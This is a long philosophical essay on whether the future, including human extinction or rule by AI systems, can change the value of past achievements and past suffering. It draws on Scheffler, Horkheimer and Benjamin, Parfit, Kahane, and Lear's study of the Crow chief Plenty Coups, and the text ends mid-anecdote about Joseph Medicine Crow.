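People live happily even though they know that they and everyone they love will die, but Scheffler predicts that they would despair if they knew that no strangers would live after them. He concludes that, in one respect, the survival of those strangers matters more to us than our own.

Wolf and Frankfurt object to Scheffler's description of our need for future people as a limit to our egoism. If I need future people for my own life to feel worthwhile, I have a selfish reason to want them to exist. Johnston objects that something can be necessary for the things we value without mattering more than they do. Without the Big Bang nobody could value anything, but we don't care more about the Big Bang than about our children. Scheffler had anticipated a similar objection with the example of oxygen. A lack of oxygen would only cause us to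 stop caring about our work, whereas we would see the end of humanity as a reason to care about it less.

Altshuler thinks the comparison is unfair. Humans have always known that they will die, so they choose projects that suit mortals, and joining an enterprise that others will continue is one way to get something done in a short life. The right comparison would be with immortals who suddenly learned they were going to die. They might have been planning to record the death of every star, and such plans would collapse just as cancer research would in an infertile world.

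Altshuler himself argues that we care about the collective afterlife largely because it lets us survive in a small way. People want to leave traces of themselves, such as children, books or ideas. Altshuler borrows from Derek Parfit, who held that a person's survival consists in connections between mental states and comes in degrees. Death breaks most of these connections, but a few remain if people later remember my thoughts or carry out my plans. The political thinker Hans Morgenthau made a related point in 1961, warning that nuclear war would destroy the chain of generations through which people live on in their works.

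Altshuler says that even people who reject Parfit's theory may be moved by this wish to survive. His account fits poets and founders of institutions well but medical researchers less well, since many of them would want patients to recover even if the cure carried no trace of the people who found it.

In her comment on Scheffler's lectures, Shiffrin asks whether we need later people to preserve the particular things we value, or only need them to go on valuing something. If people in 2300 have stopped listening to Bach because they love other music, we have lost something we were counting on according to the first view, but may have little to complain about according to the second. Cholbi observes that Scheffler, in his reply to Shiffrin, seems to put less weight on the wish to preserve things than he did in the lectures.

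### The distant end of everything

Humanity will end sooner or later anyway. Bertrand Russell gave this worry its best-known modern form in "A Free Man's Worship" (1903), where he wrote that "the whole temple of Man's achievement" must eventually be buried under the ruins of the universe. He did not conclude that the achievements were worthless. He urged people to keep their ideals without expecting the universe to conform to them, and he took comfort in the thought that the past does not change, much as Frankl later did with his image of the granary.

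Scheffler discusses a scene from Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall* in which nine-year-old Alvy Singer refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. His doctor assures him that this won't happen for billions of years. Scheffler observes that Alvy might have a point if the universe were going to break apart soon after his death. Most people seem to need humanity to last for a long and indefinite time, but not forever. Scheffler isn't sure that they have a reason for this. He suspects that we don't know how to fit billions of years into our thinking about what matters.

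Thomas Nagel argued in "The Absurd" (1971) that if nothing we do now will matter in a million years, then by the same reasoning nothing about the world in a million years matters now. That includes the fact that our deeds will not matter then. He added that if their mattering now isn't enough to make them worthwhile, it is hard to see how their mattering in a million years could be. He also observed that many justifications are complete within life. Nobody needs a further purpose for taking aspirin for a headache or for stopping a child from touching a hot stove.

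This is a good answer to Alvy because it shows that if distance in time makes our lives unimportant to the far future, it also makes the far future unimportant to us. But it does not show that cancer research would keep its value in an infertile world. That research would lose much of its point because the patients it was meant for would never exist, and this would be true even if they had been expected next year.

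Altshuler discusses a similar objection to Simone de Beauvoir, who held that whatever we finish is only a point of departure for other people's projects. The objection is that if my work is not meaningful by itself, it is unclear why it would become meaningful when somebody else takes it up. Altshuler replies that, for Beauvoir, the work is meaningful because others could take it up, even if they refuse. An unread book meets this condition as long as there are other people who could read it, which excludes a book written by the last person alive.

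### Johnston's Ponzi objection

A Ponzi scheme pays its early investors with money from later ones, so it collapses when nobody new joins. Johnston argues that Scheffler's view threatens to make human life work in the same way. He begins by asking what sort of future we need. Suppose that our descendants will be nothing but gangster families fighting across the galaxy, or docile food for aliens. Johnston would find this at least as demoralising as extinction. It therefore seems that our successors must have worthwhile lives themselves. But if we need worthwhile lives to follow ours, so do they. The argument then runs backwards from the end of history:

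1. A generation can live worthwhile lives only if some later generation does.
2. Humanity will end, so there will be a last generation, N.
3. No generation follows N, so the people of N do not live worthwhile lives.
4. Only N follows generation N − 1, so the people of N − 1 do not live worthwhile lives either.
5. The same reasoning applies to N − 2, and to every generation back to the first.

It follows that no human being has ever had a worthwhile life. Johnston thinks this is obviously false, so he rejects the first premise. He also rejects Scheffler's weaker claim, that we need humanity merely to continue, because he thinks anyone who accepts it will find it hard to resist the stronger one. In his view, people have already had so much joy that human life has been worthwhile however it ends.

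Kauppinen, in *Flourishing and Finitude* (2014), agrees that the alien food farm would be demoralising, but he thinks this is because our efforts would do nothing for those descendants and they would not continue anything we had begun. He argues that many of our activities have less point unless they have a realistic chance of benefiting later generations, even if those generations do not flourish. If this claim replaces the first premise, the argument fails at the fourth step. The people of generation N may be unable to live as well as we can at our best, but the people of N − 1 can still make their own lives better by developing a medicine that eases N's last years, and earlier generations can do still more. John Danaher, writing for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, finds this version plausible, though he refers to "human-like beings", which leaves room for artificial successors.

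Kauppinen also argues that a flourishing future is not enough. In what he calls a Reset Event, a catastrophe destroys every trace of human activity and kills everyone except a few babies, whom friendly animals raise. Their descendants eventually develop their own science and art. They may live very well, but they inherit nothing from us except their genes. Kauppinen thinks we should find this prospect about as demoralising as doomsday. If he is right, the existence of future humans matters less than their having some connection to what we did.

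Kauppinen adds that each activity has a "meaning horizon", a number of generations beyond which a longer future adds nothing to its point. A cure for cancer might be just as worthwhile if it helped 100 generations as if it helped 101. He does not say how to find the horizon or why making a lasting difference matters so much. His idea implies that humanity's end threatens the oldest works least. People have worshipped in Cologne Cathedral for centuries, and if the masons' horizon has already passed, the end of humanity tomorrow would take nothing away from what they achieved. It would take away much more from researchers who completed a vaccine last month. The reply fails only for people whose goal was to build something that would last forever, which they could not have achieved anyway.

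### Humanity's unfinished projects

Jonathan Knutzen argues in "Unfinished Business" (2023) that extinction would be bad partly because it would prevent developments that would make human history more meaningful as a whole. He treats the meaning of that history as more than the sum of the meaning in individual lives. His main example is science. If humanity died out halfway to understanding the universe, a physicist could still have had a deeply meaningful career, but humanity's project would be unfinished.

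Knutzen thinks that this reason to continue would disappear if humanity ever completed science and its other great tasks, and that it would never have arisen if humanity had not begun any. Masny (2025), in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, disputes both points. He asks what would follow if collective meaning resembled the meaning of an individual life on Wolf's account, which holds that meaning comes from actively engaging in worthwhile projects that one cares about. He does not try to prove that collective meaning exists.

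Some such projects, unlike the building of the Sagrada Família church in Barcelona, can never be finished. Humanity cannot complete the making of art. Nor can it finish the work of treating people decently, since even laws against slavery need constant enforcement. A person who has never done anything worthwhile also has good reason to start. Similarly, even if humanity had never attempted science or art, dying out would deprive it of the chance to begin.

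Masny also questions Knutzen's claim that collective meaning is essentially historical. Masny compares two histories in which the same billions of people complete science together with equal commitment, one over fifty years and the other over five thousand, and finds them equally meaningful, other things being equal. On this view, a long future matters because it gives people more opportunity for meaningful work, just as it gives them more opportunity for happiness.

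These views differ over what extinction would do to the science we already have. If a collective project needs to reach its goal, extinction would leave four centuries of physics as an unfinished project. This would be a defect in the whole, but someone who follows Moore could still say that Newton's own work was worth as much as before. If meaning comes from the engagement itself, as Wolf holds, extinction would stop humanity from adding more meaning to its history, but those four centuries would keep their meaning.

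## Past suffering: the dispute between Max Horkheimer and Walter Benjamin

People developed modern physics in the same four centuries that included the Atlantic slave trade and two world wars. A long future might make that physics more important than it is now, but it is harder to see what any future could do for someone who died on a slave ship. In 1937 Max Horkheimer and Walter Benjamin, two German thinkers in exile from the Nazis, disagreed about this in a few lines.

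### A letter and two replies

Horkheimer directed the Institute for Social Research, a group of Marxist scholars who had moved from Frankfurt to New York. Benjamin, a critic living in Paris, sent him an essay on the art collector Eduard Fuchs for the Institute's journal. As Neocleous recounts in *Let the dead bury their dead*, Benjamin had written that historical materialism, Marx's theory of history, treats the work of the past as still uncompleted.

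Horkheimer replied on 16 March 1937 in a letter that Bohn (2019) quotes at length in *Historiography and Remembrance*. He was willing to let the sentence stand, with a reservation. He wrote that past injustice has happened and is over, and that the dead are really dead. Anyone who takes the incompleteness of the past entirely seriously must believe in the Last Judgement, and Horkheimer was too much of a materialist for that. He then suggested that good and bad perhaps differ in this respect, in that the injustice, terror and pain of the past are beyond repair, while time largely undoes what was good in people's joys and works. He thought this was true above all of individual lives, in which death seals unhappiness but not happiness.

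Benjamin copied the passage into convolute N, the folder of notes on the theory of history for his *Arcades Project*, an unfinished study of nineteenth-century Paris. He replied there that history is a form of remembrance as well as a science, and that remembrance can modify what science has established. It can make incomplete happiness complete and complete suffering incomplete. He admitted that this was theology. Jacobin's *Walter Benjamin's Final Prophecy* (2024) quotes another remark from the project, in which he compared his thinking to a blotting pad soaked in theological ink.

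Benjamin coined his word for remembrance, *Eingedenken*. Bohn connects it with a Jewish tradition in which remembering an event means making it active again in the present. At the Passover meal, for example, families retell the escape from Egypt as something that happened to them.

Benjamin (1940) returned to the subject in *On the Concept of History*, which he wrote that spring, a few months before he killed himself at the Spanish border while fleeing the Nazis. He wrote that every generation has a "weak messianic power" on which the past has a claim, meaning that the living can do a little of what believers expect the Messiah to do for the dead. But he warned that "not even the dead will be safe from the enemy" if the enemy wins. He meant fascism and, behind it, the long line of rulers who inherited their power from earlier conquerors.

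One of Benjamin's examples involved Germany's Social Democrats rather than fascists. He accused them of almost erasing, within three decades, the name of Louis-Auguste Blanqui, a French revolutionary feared in the nineteenth century. He thought this harmed the living too, because oppressed people draw their anger and their willingness to make sacrifices from the thought of enslaved ancestors, not liberated grandchildren. Unlike Scheffler's cancer researchers, who need people to come after them, Benjamin's rebels depend more on the people who came before.

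### Whether suffering is more permanent than achievement

A young woman in medieval Cologne might have sung beautifully and died in agony of the plague. Nobody can relieve her pain now, and her songs are gone, along with everyone who heard them. On Horkheimer's view, her pain still counts in full but her singing hardly counts. Works usually last longer than songs, but they also decay or lose their audience.

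On this view, a bad future could greatly reduce the value of the past. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the joys and works of some century were worth 10 and its suffering −10. AI systems that cared nothing for human works might reduce the 10 to 2 by destroying them. The −10 would remain, so the century's total value would fall from 0 to −8. Kinder AI systems might preserve the 10 or even add to it, but they could not change the −10.

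Taken literally, the view also implies that the past gets worse even without a catastrophe. Joys fade and buildings fall down under every government, so each century would get worse on balance as it receded into the past. That is hard to believe, because the thirteenth century was no better in 1300 than it is now.

The woman's pain and her singing are equally past. In *History and Persons*, Kahane writes that time cannot erase the badness of pain, though it changes how the pain matters, since nobody can prevent it any more. He also lists virtue and achievement alongside suffering and death among the things that make the past matter. If time does not erase the badness of pain, it is unclear why it should erase the goodness of a song, and death makes both unchangeable. Horkheimer also cannot rely on the fact that joys do not last, because pains do not last either, and people in pain want them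 to stop.

Horkheimer's contrast seems convincing partly because it compares painful experiences with works. The harm of a pain is complete when the pain ends, whereas a cathedral or a vaccine continues to have admirers or effects, which later rulers can stop. But bad things can have lasting effects too. Bombs that American aircraft dropped on Laos before 1973 still kill people, and a good government could clear them. So the relevant distinction is between what people have already experienced and what is still to come, rather than between bad and good. Later rulers can't change the fact that a vaccine has saved lives, just as they can't change the plague victim's pain.

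This argument still leaves a narrower asymmetry, which is that wrongs call for repair in a way that joys do not. If a court convicts an innocent woman, she has a claim to an apology and compensation, and if she dies in prison, nobody can ever give them to her. Someone who dies after a lifetime of happy evenings at concerts has no such unmet claim. This asymmetry is enough to support Horkheimer's claim in his published essays, quoted by Neocleous, that even a better society would bring no compensation for the misery of past ages. But it does not show that a bad future could cancel the good in the past.

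Suffering may also carry more weight than good things do. Kahane thinks that when we wish the past had been different, the evils that befell its worst-off people should count for much more than the chance of even nicer lives for the well-off. Someone who agrees may judge history bad on balance, but because of how much suffering counts rather than how long it lasts.

### What remembrance can change

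Rolf Tiedemann, who edited Benjamin's works, agreed with Horkheimer that nothing can make up for past suffering. He held that remembrance may be a purpose of art but not a basis for politics. Bohn replies that remembering past injustice makes people alert to injustice now, which prepares them to act. Neocleous argues that Horkheimer missed the point, because Benjamin knew that nobody could wake the dead but thought people must keep alive the wish to do so by carrying on the struggles of the dead.

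These are good reasons to remember, but they support a weaker claim than the one Benjamin made in 1937. They show that remembrance can change what living people do, not that it makes suffering any less complete for the person who suffered.

A reading closer to Benjamin's words starts from a note at the end of the theses, where he observes that an event becomes historical only afterwards, through other events that may come thousands of years later. This is close to Danto's point about narrative sentences. When strikers die in prison and their strike collapses, a historian at the time can describe only a defeat. If a successful labour movement later grows out of their example, the same deaths become part of its beginnings. Later success may redeem earlier hardship within one life, but that person is there to enjoy it. The strikers are dead, so the movement's success changes the significance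 of their deaths but not how they fared.

If Benjamin is right that remembrance can complete the happiness of the dead and reopen their suffering, then whoever controls memory has power over both. This uncomfortable consequence may explain his alarm. Horkheimer's view is bleaker, but it implies that no future tyrant can harm the dead.

### Forgetting, lying, defeat and the failure to make amends

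A later power could forget the dead, lie about them, defeat the cause they died for, or fail to make amends for what they suffered. Each of these might count as making the dead unsafe.

Forgetting is the most common of these. Most people are forgotten within a few generations, as most of the masons of Cologne Cathedral have been. In drafts published in English as *On the Concept of History & Paralipomena* (2006), Benjamin remarks that it is harder to honour the memory of the anonymous than that of the famous, and he dedicates the writing of history to the anonymous. Forgetting ends people's appreciation of what the dead did without taking anything away from the lives they led.

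Whether forgetting the dead wrongs anyone depends on whether the living have a duty to remember them. In *Die Idee anamnetischer Solidarität*, Teichert (2009) identifies five arguments for anamnestic solidarity, or solidarity with the dead through remembrance. One appeals to justice in a strong sense and requires religious or metaphysical assumptions. A more modest argument rests on the good that remembrance does for people close to the victims. That argument no longer applies once no such people are left, so it can't explain why anyone should remember the victims of a medieval massacre.

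Kahane offers a simpler reason to remember past suffering. It matters, and people ought to know and care about what matters even when they can't do anything about it. This argument doesn't depend on a Messiah or on surviving relatives. It would give people in the year 3000 a reason to learn about Auschwitz, unless AI systems had erased the records by then. Neocleous reports that the philosopher Axel Honneth doubts whether it makes sense to speak of communicating with the dead. Perhaps it doesn't, but a duty to someone does not always require an answer from them. Most people think they should keep a promise to a dying friend after the friend has died.

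Lying about the dead goes further than forgetting them because it gives them a false history. In the spring of 1940, while Benjamin was working on his theses, the Soviet secret police shot about 22,000 Polish prisoners in the forest of Katyn and at other sites. After German troops found graves at Katyn in 1943, the Soviet government blamed the Germans, and it did not admit responsibility until 1990. People can correct such a lie as long as graves and documents survive. The admission gave the victims back their true history, but Horkheimer would rightly add that it gave them back nothing else.

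A society can also remember people accurately and honour them while destroying what they fought for. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, and in 1802 Napoleon sent troops to restore it. On the island of Guadeloupe, Louis Delgrès, an officer who had led the resistance, blew himself up with several hundred followers rather than surrender. Slavery returned and lasted until 1848. A slave-owning government could have put up a statue of Delgrès, and his cause would still have been defeated. But much depends on what he and his followers wanted, as it did for Portmore's prisoners of war. If they died to end slavery, they failed for 46 years, and a future government could make them fail again by restoring it. They may instead have died to avoid living as slaves themselves, in which case they succeeded that day and no one has been able to reverse it since.

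Even a kind ruler could defeat causes that some of the dead suffered for. AI systems that nobody could vote out would defeat the cause of those who suffered for the right to vote, even if the systems remembered every suffragette and treated women perfectly well.

The failure to make amends fits Horkheimer's letter best. When the British parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it set aside £20 million in compensation for the slave owners and nothing for the people they had enslaved. It could have put this right while those people were alive. A government can still apologise or pay their descendants, and there may be strong reasons to do so, but no later ruler, however rich or well-meaning, can compensate the people who were enslaved.

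### Whether a good future could justify past suffering

In Fyodor Dostoevsky's novel *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880), Ivan Karamazov makes the best-known refusal to let a happy ending justify the suffering that came before it. He tells his brother Alyosha, a novice monk, about cruelties that adults have inflicted on children. In one story, an eight-year-old serf boy throws a stone and hurts a general's favourite dog, and the general has his hounds tear the boy to pieces in front of the boy's mother. Ivan is willing to suppose that the world will end in a harmony so complete that everyone will understand why all this had to happen, but he still refuses to take part in it, saying that he respectfully returns his ticket.

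Ivan argues that sending the general to hell would not help, because the boy has already suffered. He says the mother may forgive the general for her own grief, but she has no right to forgive him for what he did to her son. Ivan then asks Alyosha whether he would agree to create a world in which everyone is finally happy, if he could do so only by torturing one small child to death. Alyosha says he would not. Ivan's position is harsher than Horkheimer's, because Ivan thinks that even a Last Judgement would come too late, while Horkheimer thought that a Last Judgement, if there were one, would leave the past open.

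Alyosha's answer is about whether to inflict suffering for the sake of a good future, but people who look back on history are judging suffering that has already happened. They can refuse to call it justified and still ask whether the good in history outweighs it.

In *On what matters*, Parfit (2011) is inclined to think that the parts of the past he knows about have been worth it in hedonistic utilitarian terms, since they contained more happiness than suffering. He also discusses whether the future will make history as a whole worth it, which Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, describes as a brief and inconclusive discussion that leans towards yes. Weighing total happiness against total suffering allows one person's happiness to make up for another person's agony, and Ivan would not accept that as a justification however much happiness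 there was.

The total is also in doubt. In *Was evolution worth it?* (2022), Kahane points out that quadrillions of sentient beings suffered over millions of years before the first humans appeared. He thinks the world was probably already at an enormous deficit by then, and doubts that humanity has made it up or ever will. If he is right, a flourishing human history would add only a little to a very bad total. Parfit's favourable verdict covered only the parts of the past he knew something about.

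Parfit (2017) ends the third volume of *On What Matters*, which appeared shortly after his death, with the thought that some of our successors might live lives and create worlds that would have given everyone, including the people who suffered most, reasons to be glad that the universe exists. But he says that these worlds would give such reasons "though failing to justify past suffering".

These two claims are compatible because they involve different comparisons. Someone who is glad that the universe exists prefers it to no universe at all. Justifying the boy's death would require showing at least that the good future could not have come about without it, and his death did nothing for anyone's future. So we can be glad that the world exists and still wish that the general had not set his dogs on the boy.

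Parfit's claim about those who suffered most is harder to accept. The boy's own life gave him little good to weigh against how it ended, so any reason he had to be glad would have to come from the lives of strangers. People can have such reasons, as when a dying patient is pleased that a new drug will save others. But Ivan could object that nobody is entitled to be glad on the boy's behalf, just as nobody is entitled to forgive on his behalf. Parfit says only that the boy would have had a reason to be glad, not that others are entitled to be glad on his behalf.

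Parfit twice writes of "descendants or successors", and he also mentions "supra-humans". He does not mention AI systems here, but his wording allows for successors who are not human. The passage requires that their lives be good, but not that humans govern them.

### Regretting horrors to which we owe our existence

Almost nobody born since the Second World War would have existed without it, because the war changed who met whom and when they had children. Kahane is almost certain that he would not exist if the Holocaust had not happened. Yet people mourn on Holocaust memorial days and celebrate their birthdays. The philosophers Robert Adams and Saul Smilansky argued that these attitudes conflict, since nobody can consistently prefer, all things considered, both that the Holocaust had never happened and that they exist.

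Kahane thinks that serious regret must be about things that could realistically have happened, which rules out a history in which the Allies kidnap Hitler and replace him with Charlie Chaplin, who then ends the war. So we have to choose between regretting the Holocaust and being glad without reservation that we were born, and he doesn't find the choice difficult. Giving up our regret would mean treating our own births as the purpose of all history, and the victims as collateral damage. He thinks we should regret the Holocaust without reservation and be glad of our own lives only conditionally: given that it happened, it is good that we are here.

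Large numbers of happy people do not change this. If we added up the well-being of everyone who has actually lived, the billions of decent lives that began after 1945 would probably outweigh the horrors of the war, and we would have to prefer that the war had happened. Kahane finds this conclusion deeply wrong. The same should hold for a future in which trillions of people live well, whether under human or AI rule. They would owe their existence to our wars as well as earlier ones, but they could be glad of their lives without concluding that any of those wars had been worth it.

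But regretting one catastrophe can lead us to regret earlier events too. If the Black Death had not struck in the fourteenth century, there would almost certainly have been no Holocaust, because nearly everyone born after 1353, including the Holocaust's victims, would never have existed. Someone who wants history to contain as little suffering as possible should therefore wish for changes at its beginning, or even before there were humans. Adams objected that we regret a catastrophe for the sake of the people who suffered in it, so it makes little sense to wish that those people had never existed.

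Kahane agrees with this objection. He imagines a group of people whose lives were worth only 1 because of a tragedy. In one alternative history, the same people have lives worth 7. In another, they never exist, and different people have lives worth 12. The second alternative is better from an impersonal standpoint, but from what he calls a person-centred standpoint we should prefer the first, because only it is better for the people who suffered. We can wish, for the sake of a woman who died in slavery on a Jamaican plantation, that she had lived in freedom and died of old age, but wishing that a happier stranger had existed in her place would not be a wish for her sake.

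He gives some weight to the interests of merely possible people. He thinks we have some reason not to wish for a history that would have brought miserable people into existence, even if that history would have been slightly better for those who actually lived.

This distinction also explains much of the dispute between Horkheimer and Benjamin. On a purely impersonal view, enough happiness among later strangers can make up for the misery of the plantation. Horkheimer's claim that a better society does not compensate for past suffering makes sense only if the victims themselves are what matters. Benjamin cared about the same people, so he looked for something the living could still do for them.

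Benjamin also thought that nobody could contemplate the origins of the great works of culture without horror, because they rest on the toil of nameless people as well as on genius. Cologne Cathedral has a darker connection with past suffering through the Black Death, which reached the city in 1349, about a century after building began. Without the plague, almost none of the people who finished the cathedral's towers in 1880 would have existed. Anyone who wishes that the plague had never come must therefore prefer a history without those builders and without anything they made. It would have been better if the plague had never come, but that does not make their work any less skilful or less worth admiring.

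## The Crow nation after the buffalo: a people who survived but lost control of their future

The Crow, a Native American people of the northern Plains, lost most of their control over their future in the nineteenth century, but they survived as a people and remembered what earlier generations had achieved. If those achievements lost value, it cannot be because the Crow died out or forgot them.

The Crow, who call themselves the Apsáalooke, hunted buffalo across much of what is now Montana and Wyoming. The Crow historian Joseph Medicine Crow told Bull in the radio programme *Joseph Medicine Crow* that one of their chiefs described this country in 1868 as the floor of a single tipi, with poles at the Black Hills, at Yellowstone Lake and at two points on the Missouri. The Crow fought the Sioux, the Cheyenne and other tribes for this land, and sided with the United States in its wars against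 those tribes. The army never defeated them, but a treaty of 1868 confined them to a reservation, the government ordered the tribes to stop fighting one another, and by the mid-1880s hunters had killed nearly all the buffalo. The government often broke its agreements with Native Americans, so we cannot tell from the Crow case what kinder rule by outsiders would have done.

Plenty Coups was born around 1848, fought as a young man and later became principal chief of the Crow. In the late 1920s he told his life story to the writer Frank Linderman. He ended it with the loss of the buffalo. He said his people's hearts then fell to the ground and nobody could lift them, and added, "After this nothing happened." When he told Linderman this, he had spent more than forty years on the reservation, where he farmed, led his people and travelled to Washington to defend their land.

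### What it took to count coup

Plenty Coups's Crow name means roughly "many achievements". A coup was an act of bravery against an enemy, and it did not require killing him. Time's *Books* column listed several kinds when it reviewed Linderman's newly published biography. A warrior could strike an armed enemy with a stick, whip or bow before otherwise harming him, take his weapons while he was alive, hit his fortifications under fire, or steal a horse tied to a lodge in his camp.

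A Crow man became a chief by touching a fallen enemy, taking a weapon in hand-to-hand combat, stealing a horse and leading a war party for which the retired chiefs had chosen him. Medicine Crow explained to Bull why these deeds were dangerous. An enemy who had fallen off his horse might be bait, with a loaded rifle in his hands and his friends close by. The best horses stood outside the lodges, each tied by a rope to the arm of its owner, who slept inside.

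### Lear's reading of the remark

Jonathan Lear, a philosopher and psychoanalyst at the University of Chicago who died in 2025, built his book *Radical Hope* (2006) around Plenty Coups's remark. Lear asks what Plenty Coups might have meant if he was saying something true. He does not claim to know what Plenty Coups really meant, as he explains in *Radical Hope Retrospective*, a University of Notre Dame interview about the book. He sets aside the obvious interpretation, that Plenty Coups or his people were depressed, because it turns a statement about the world into one about a state of mind.

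His argument begins with counting coups. As Charles Taylor explains in a 2007 review in The New York Review of Books, Lear connects the practice with nomads' need to defend hunting grounds that moved with the herds. A warrior who planted his coup-stick in front of the enemy had to hold that spot or die, and counting coup forced the enemy to acknowledge a boundary the Crow had set. The act therefore required an enemy, a disputed territory and people who understood what the stick meant. After the wars between tribes ended, a man could still push a stick into the ground, but in Lear's words "nothing can count as counting coups".

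Lear illustrates this with a restaurant. If a waiter tells a customer that she can't have a buffalo burger because the last buffalo is dead, she has tried to order one and failed. If restaurants had disappeared and people no longer sold one another meals, she could not even try, because nothing she said would be an order. Similarly, a Crow warrior of the 1860s could try to defend his stick and fail, but his grandson on the reservation could not make the attempt, because nothing he did would count as defending it.

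The loss affected more than the warriors. The anthropologist Robert Lowie, who visited the Crow in the early twentieth century, reported that girls as well as boys were named after a famous man's exploits, that women gained honour from their husbands' deeds, and that people prayed mostly about war. When war and hunting ended, the Crow also lost their standards for judging who was a brave man, a good father or a chief. Vishal's *When the buffalo went away* quotes a Crow grandmother who told Linderman, "I am trying to live a life I do not understand." She told him she had beaten her granddaughter with a saddle-strap for running off to a dance, and that she hoped it had helped but was ashamed of it.

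Lear concludes that Plenty Coups's remark could be literally true. If an event in a people's story has to matter by their standards, and those standards no longer apply to anything, then nothing happens. Taylor thinks this is hard for modern readers to grasp because their lives have more separate parts. If classical concerts ended, a violinist would suffer, but she could still be a good wife or work for a political movement. A former warrior had no other career, and it was unclear what he should teach his sons.

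Losing power does not by itself have this effect. The Point's *On Preservation* notes that the Crow had long feared conquest by the Sioux and had the concepts to understand it. If the Sioux had conquered them, they would have known what had happened to them and what a brave response would be. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus makes a similar point about the Athenians, who still knew what a good life was after Sparta defeated them and replaced their democracy with an oligarchy. The counting of coups ended because the way of life in which coups had a place ended, and the change of rulers mattered because it brought that about.

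### Whether the old coups lost value

The Crow could no longer do these things, but that does not settle whether their past deeds lost any value. A coup depended on a living practice, but that practice may have had to exist only when the warrior acted, not afterwards.

One of Lear's own examples gives some support to this view. In a talk summarised in the Heidegger Group's *Spring, Week 5 Meeting* (2008), he imagined a future state that abolishes marriage. People might remember what marriage was, but nobody could live as a married person. This would be a disaster for couples alive at the time, but a couple who died fifty years earlier would still have been married, and their marriage would have been no less happy. In the same way, a horse raid in 1865 met the standards of 1865, whatever happened to those standards later.

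The coups lost some of their effects. They no longer protected hunting grounds, and they could not earn a young man the command of a war party because war parties had ended. But they had already helped to feed and defend several generations. They probably still did some good on the reservation, since Plenty Coups's record as a warrior gave him authority among his people, and the delegations he led to Washington kept large areas of land under Crow control.

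The history that the coups belonged to may also have become worse as a whole. A young man who touched an enemy in 1865 was adding to a tradition he expected his sons to carry on, but it ended within twenty years. Moore could call that history sad without thinking less of what the young man did.

It is harder to argue that the final value of the coups themselves fell. A young man who rode up to an armed enemy was brave, and nothing that happened in the 1880s made his act less brave. Honour is more vulnerable than courage because it depends on other people, who can stop granting it. But the Crow kept honouring coups after the practice ended, at least those who had known it. Plenty Coups told Linderman that he had not described half of what happened in his youth and could say much more about war and stealing horses. He would have had little reason to say so if he thought these things had become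 worthless.

Dreyfus (2009), in *Comments on Jonathan Lear's Radical Hope*, argues that Lear confuses a way of life becoming impossible with its becoming unintelligible. Someone who loses the person they love still longs to have them back, whereas someone who has fallen out of love can't understand what they saw in the person and would be embarrassed to have them back. Dreyfus points out that people could feel nostalgic for buffalo burgers in both versions of Lear's restaurant story, so the old life is still intelligible in both. It would become unintelligible only if the customer became a crusading vegetarian who couldn't conceive of anyone ever wanting to eat buffalo.

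Plenty Coups left his coup-stick at the Tomb of the Unknown Soldier in Arlington. Dreyfus asks whether he meant that heroic fighting was no longer possible, or that he no longer understood why anyone would fight over territory and scalp people. Lear's *Response to Hubert Dreyfus and Nancy Sherman* (2009) holds that the Crow lost practical intelligibility, which is easy to overlook if we think only about theoretical understanding. They could still understand the old concepts but could not use them to work out how to live. If Lear is right, they could still understand past coups as achievements.

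Only the change that Dreyfus describes would threaten the value of the old coups, and even that might not lower it. The converted vegetarian thinks that eating buffalo was always wrong, not that it became wrong when she changed her mind. Similarly, if the Crow had come to find raiding repellent, they would have concluded that their ancestors had overrated it, not that the raids had stopped being admirable.

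### How much one remark can support

Lear bases much of his argument on four words that Plenty Coups spoke through a translator, as Toole notes in a chapter on Lear's use of evidence. Chokr's *Radical Hope*, a 2007 review of the book, also quotes what Plenty Coups said next, that there was little singing anywhere and that Linderman knew this part of his life as well as he did, having seen what happened to the Crow. This suggests that Plenty Coups ended his story there for a more ordinary reason, because the rest was painful and Linderman already knew it.

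Plenty Coups spoke very differently in September 1909, when chiefs from many tribes met in the valley of the Little Bighorn. The expedition leader Joseph Dixon was photographing them and recording their speeches. According to Dixon's *The Vanishing Race*, Plenty Coups called the meeting "the greatest event of my life", about twenty-five years after the buffalo had gone. This is not strong evidence either, because he was welcoming guests, interpreters translated the speeches, and Dixon wanted to show that the chiefs had embraced peace.

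Running Bird, a visiting chief, told Dixon that his children could not win honour in war as he used to, and could now get it only by working hard. If Dixon recorded him accurately, Running Bird thought a new standard had replaced the old one but still counted what he had won in battle as honour.

Lear asks only what the remark would mean if it were true in the most radical sense, so none of this refutes him. But it does make his book a better guide to what can happen to a people than to what the Crow went through.

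### Radical hope

Lear also asks how anyone could go on living well in such a situation. People usually hope for something they can describe, such as the return of the buffalo. Radical hope, as Lear calls it, is hope for "a future goodness that transcends the current ability to understand what it is". People who have it expect a good life to be possible again, though they do not yet have the concepts to describe it.

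Lear finds this hope in a dream that Plenty Coups had as a boy and shared with his tribe. It foretold the end of the Crow way of life but left open what the Crow would become. It also told him to follow the example of the chickadee, a small bird that, in Crow tradition, listens to others and learns from their successes and failures. Plenty Coups drew on the dream when he led the Crow into alliance with the United States and then into farming. He also urged young people to get an education, so that white people could no longer use their knowledge to oppress the Crow. On Lear's account, this took a new kind of courage, in which one faced an unknown future without illusions rather than holding one's ground beside a coup stick.

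Sitting Bull, the Sioux leader, thought it dishonourable to cooperate with the government. Lear declines to say whether Sitting Bull or Plenty Coups was right, though Taylor thinks Lear's account favours Plenty Coups. Chokr is less sure that events proved Plenty Coups right, and asks whether the Crow survived only by ceasing to be recognisably Crow.

### Who can say that a deed was a coup

Joseph Medicine Crow's life bears on that question. He was born on the reservation in 1913, a generation after the last raids, but his grandfather trained him to be a warrior. He had a master's degree in anthropology when he went to fight in Europe in the Second World War. He fought with red stripes painted on his arms under his uniform and an eagle feather in his helmet. He described what he did there in *The War*, a documentary series shown by PBS Wisconsin. He led seven men with explosives through artillery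 fire. In a German village he ran into an enemy soldier, knocked the rifle out of his hands, then put down his own gun to wrestle him. He had the man by the throat when the man cried out for his mother, and Medicine Crow let him go.

Later his company followed a group of mounted Germans to a farm. Before the attack at dawn, Medicine Crow slipped in among about fifty horses, made a Crow bridle from a short rope, and drove the herd away. He sang a Crow praise song as he rode.

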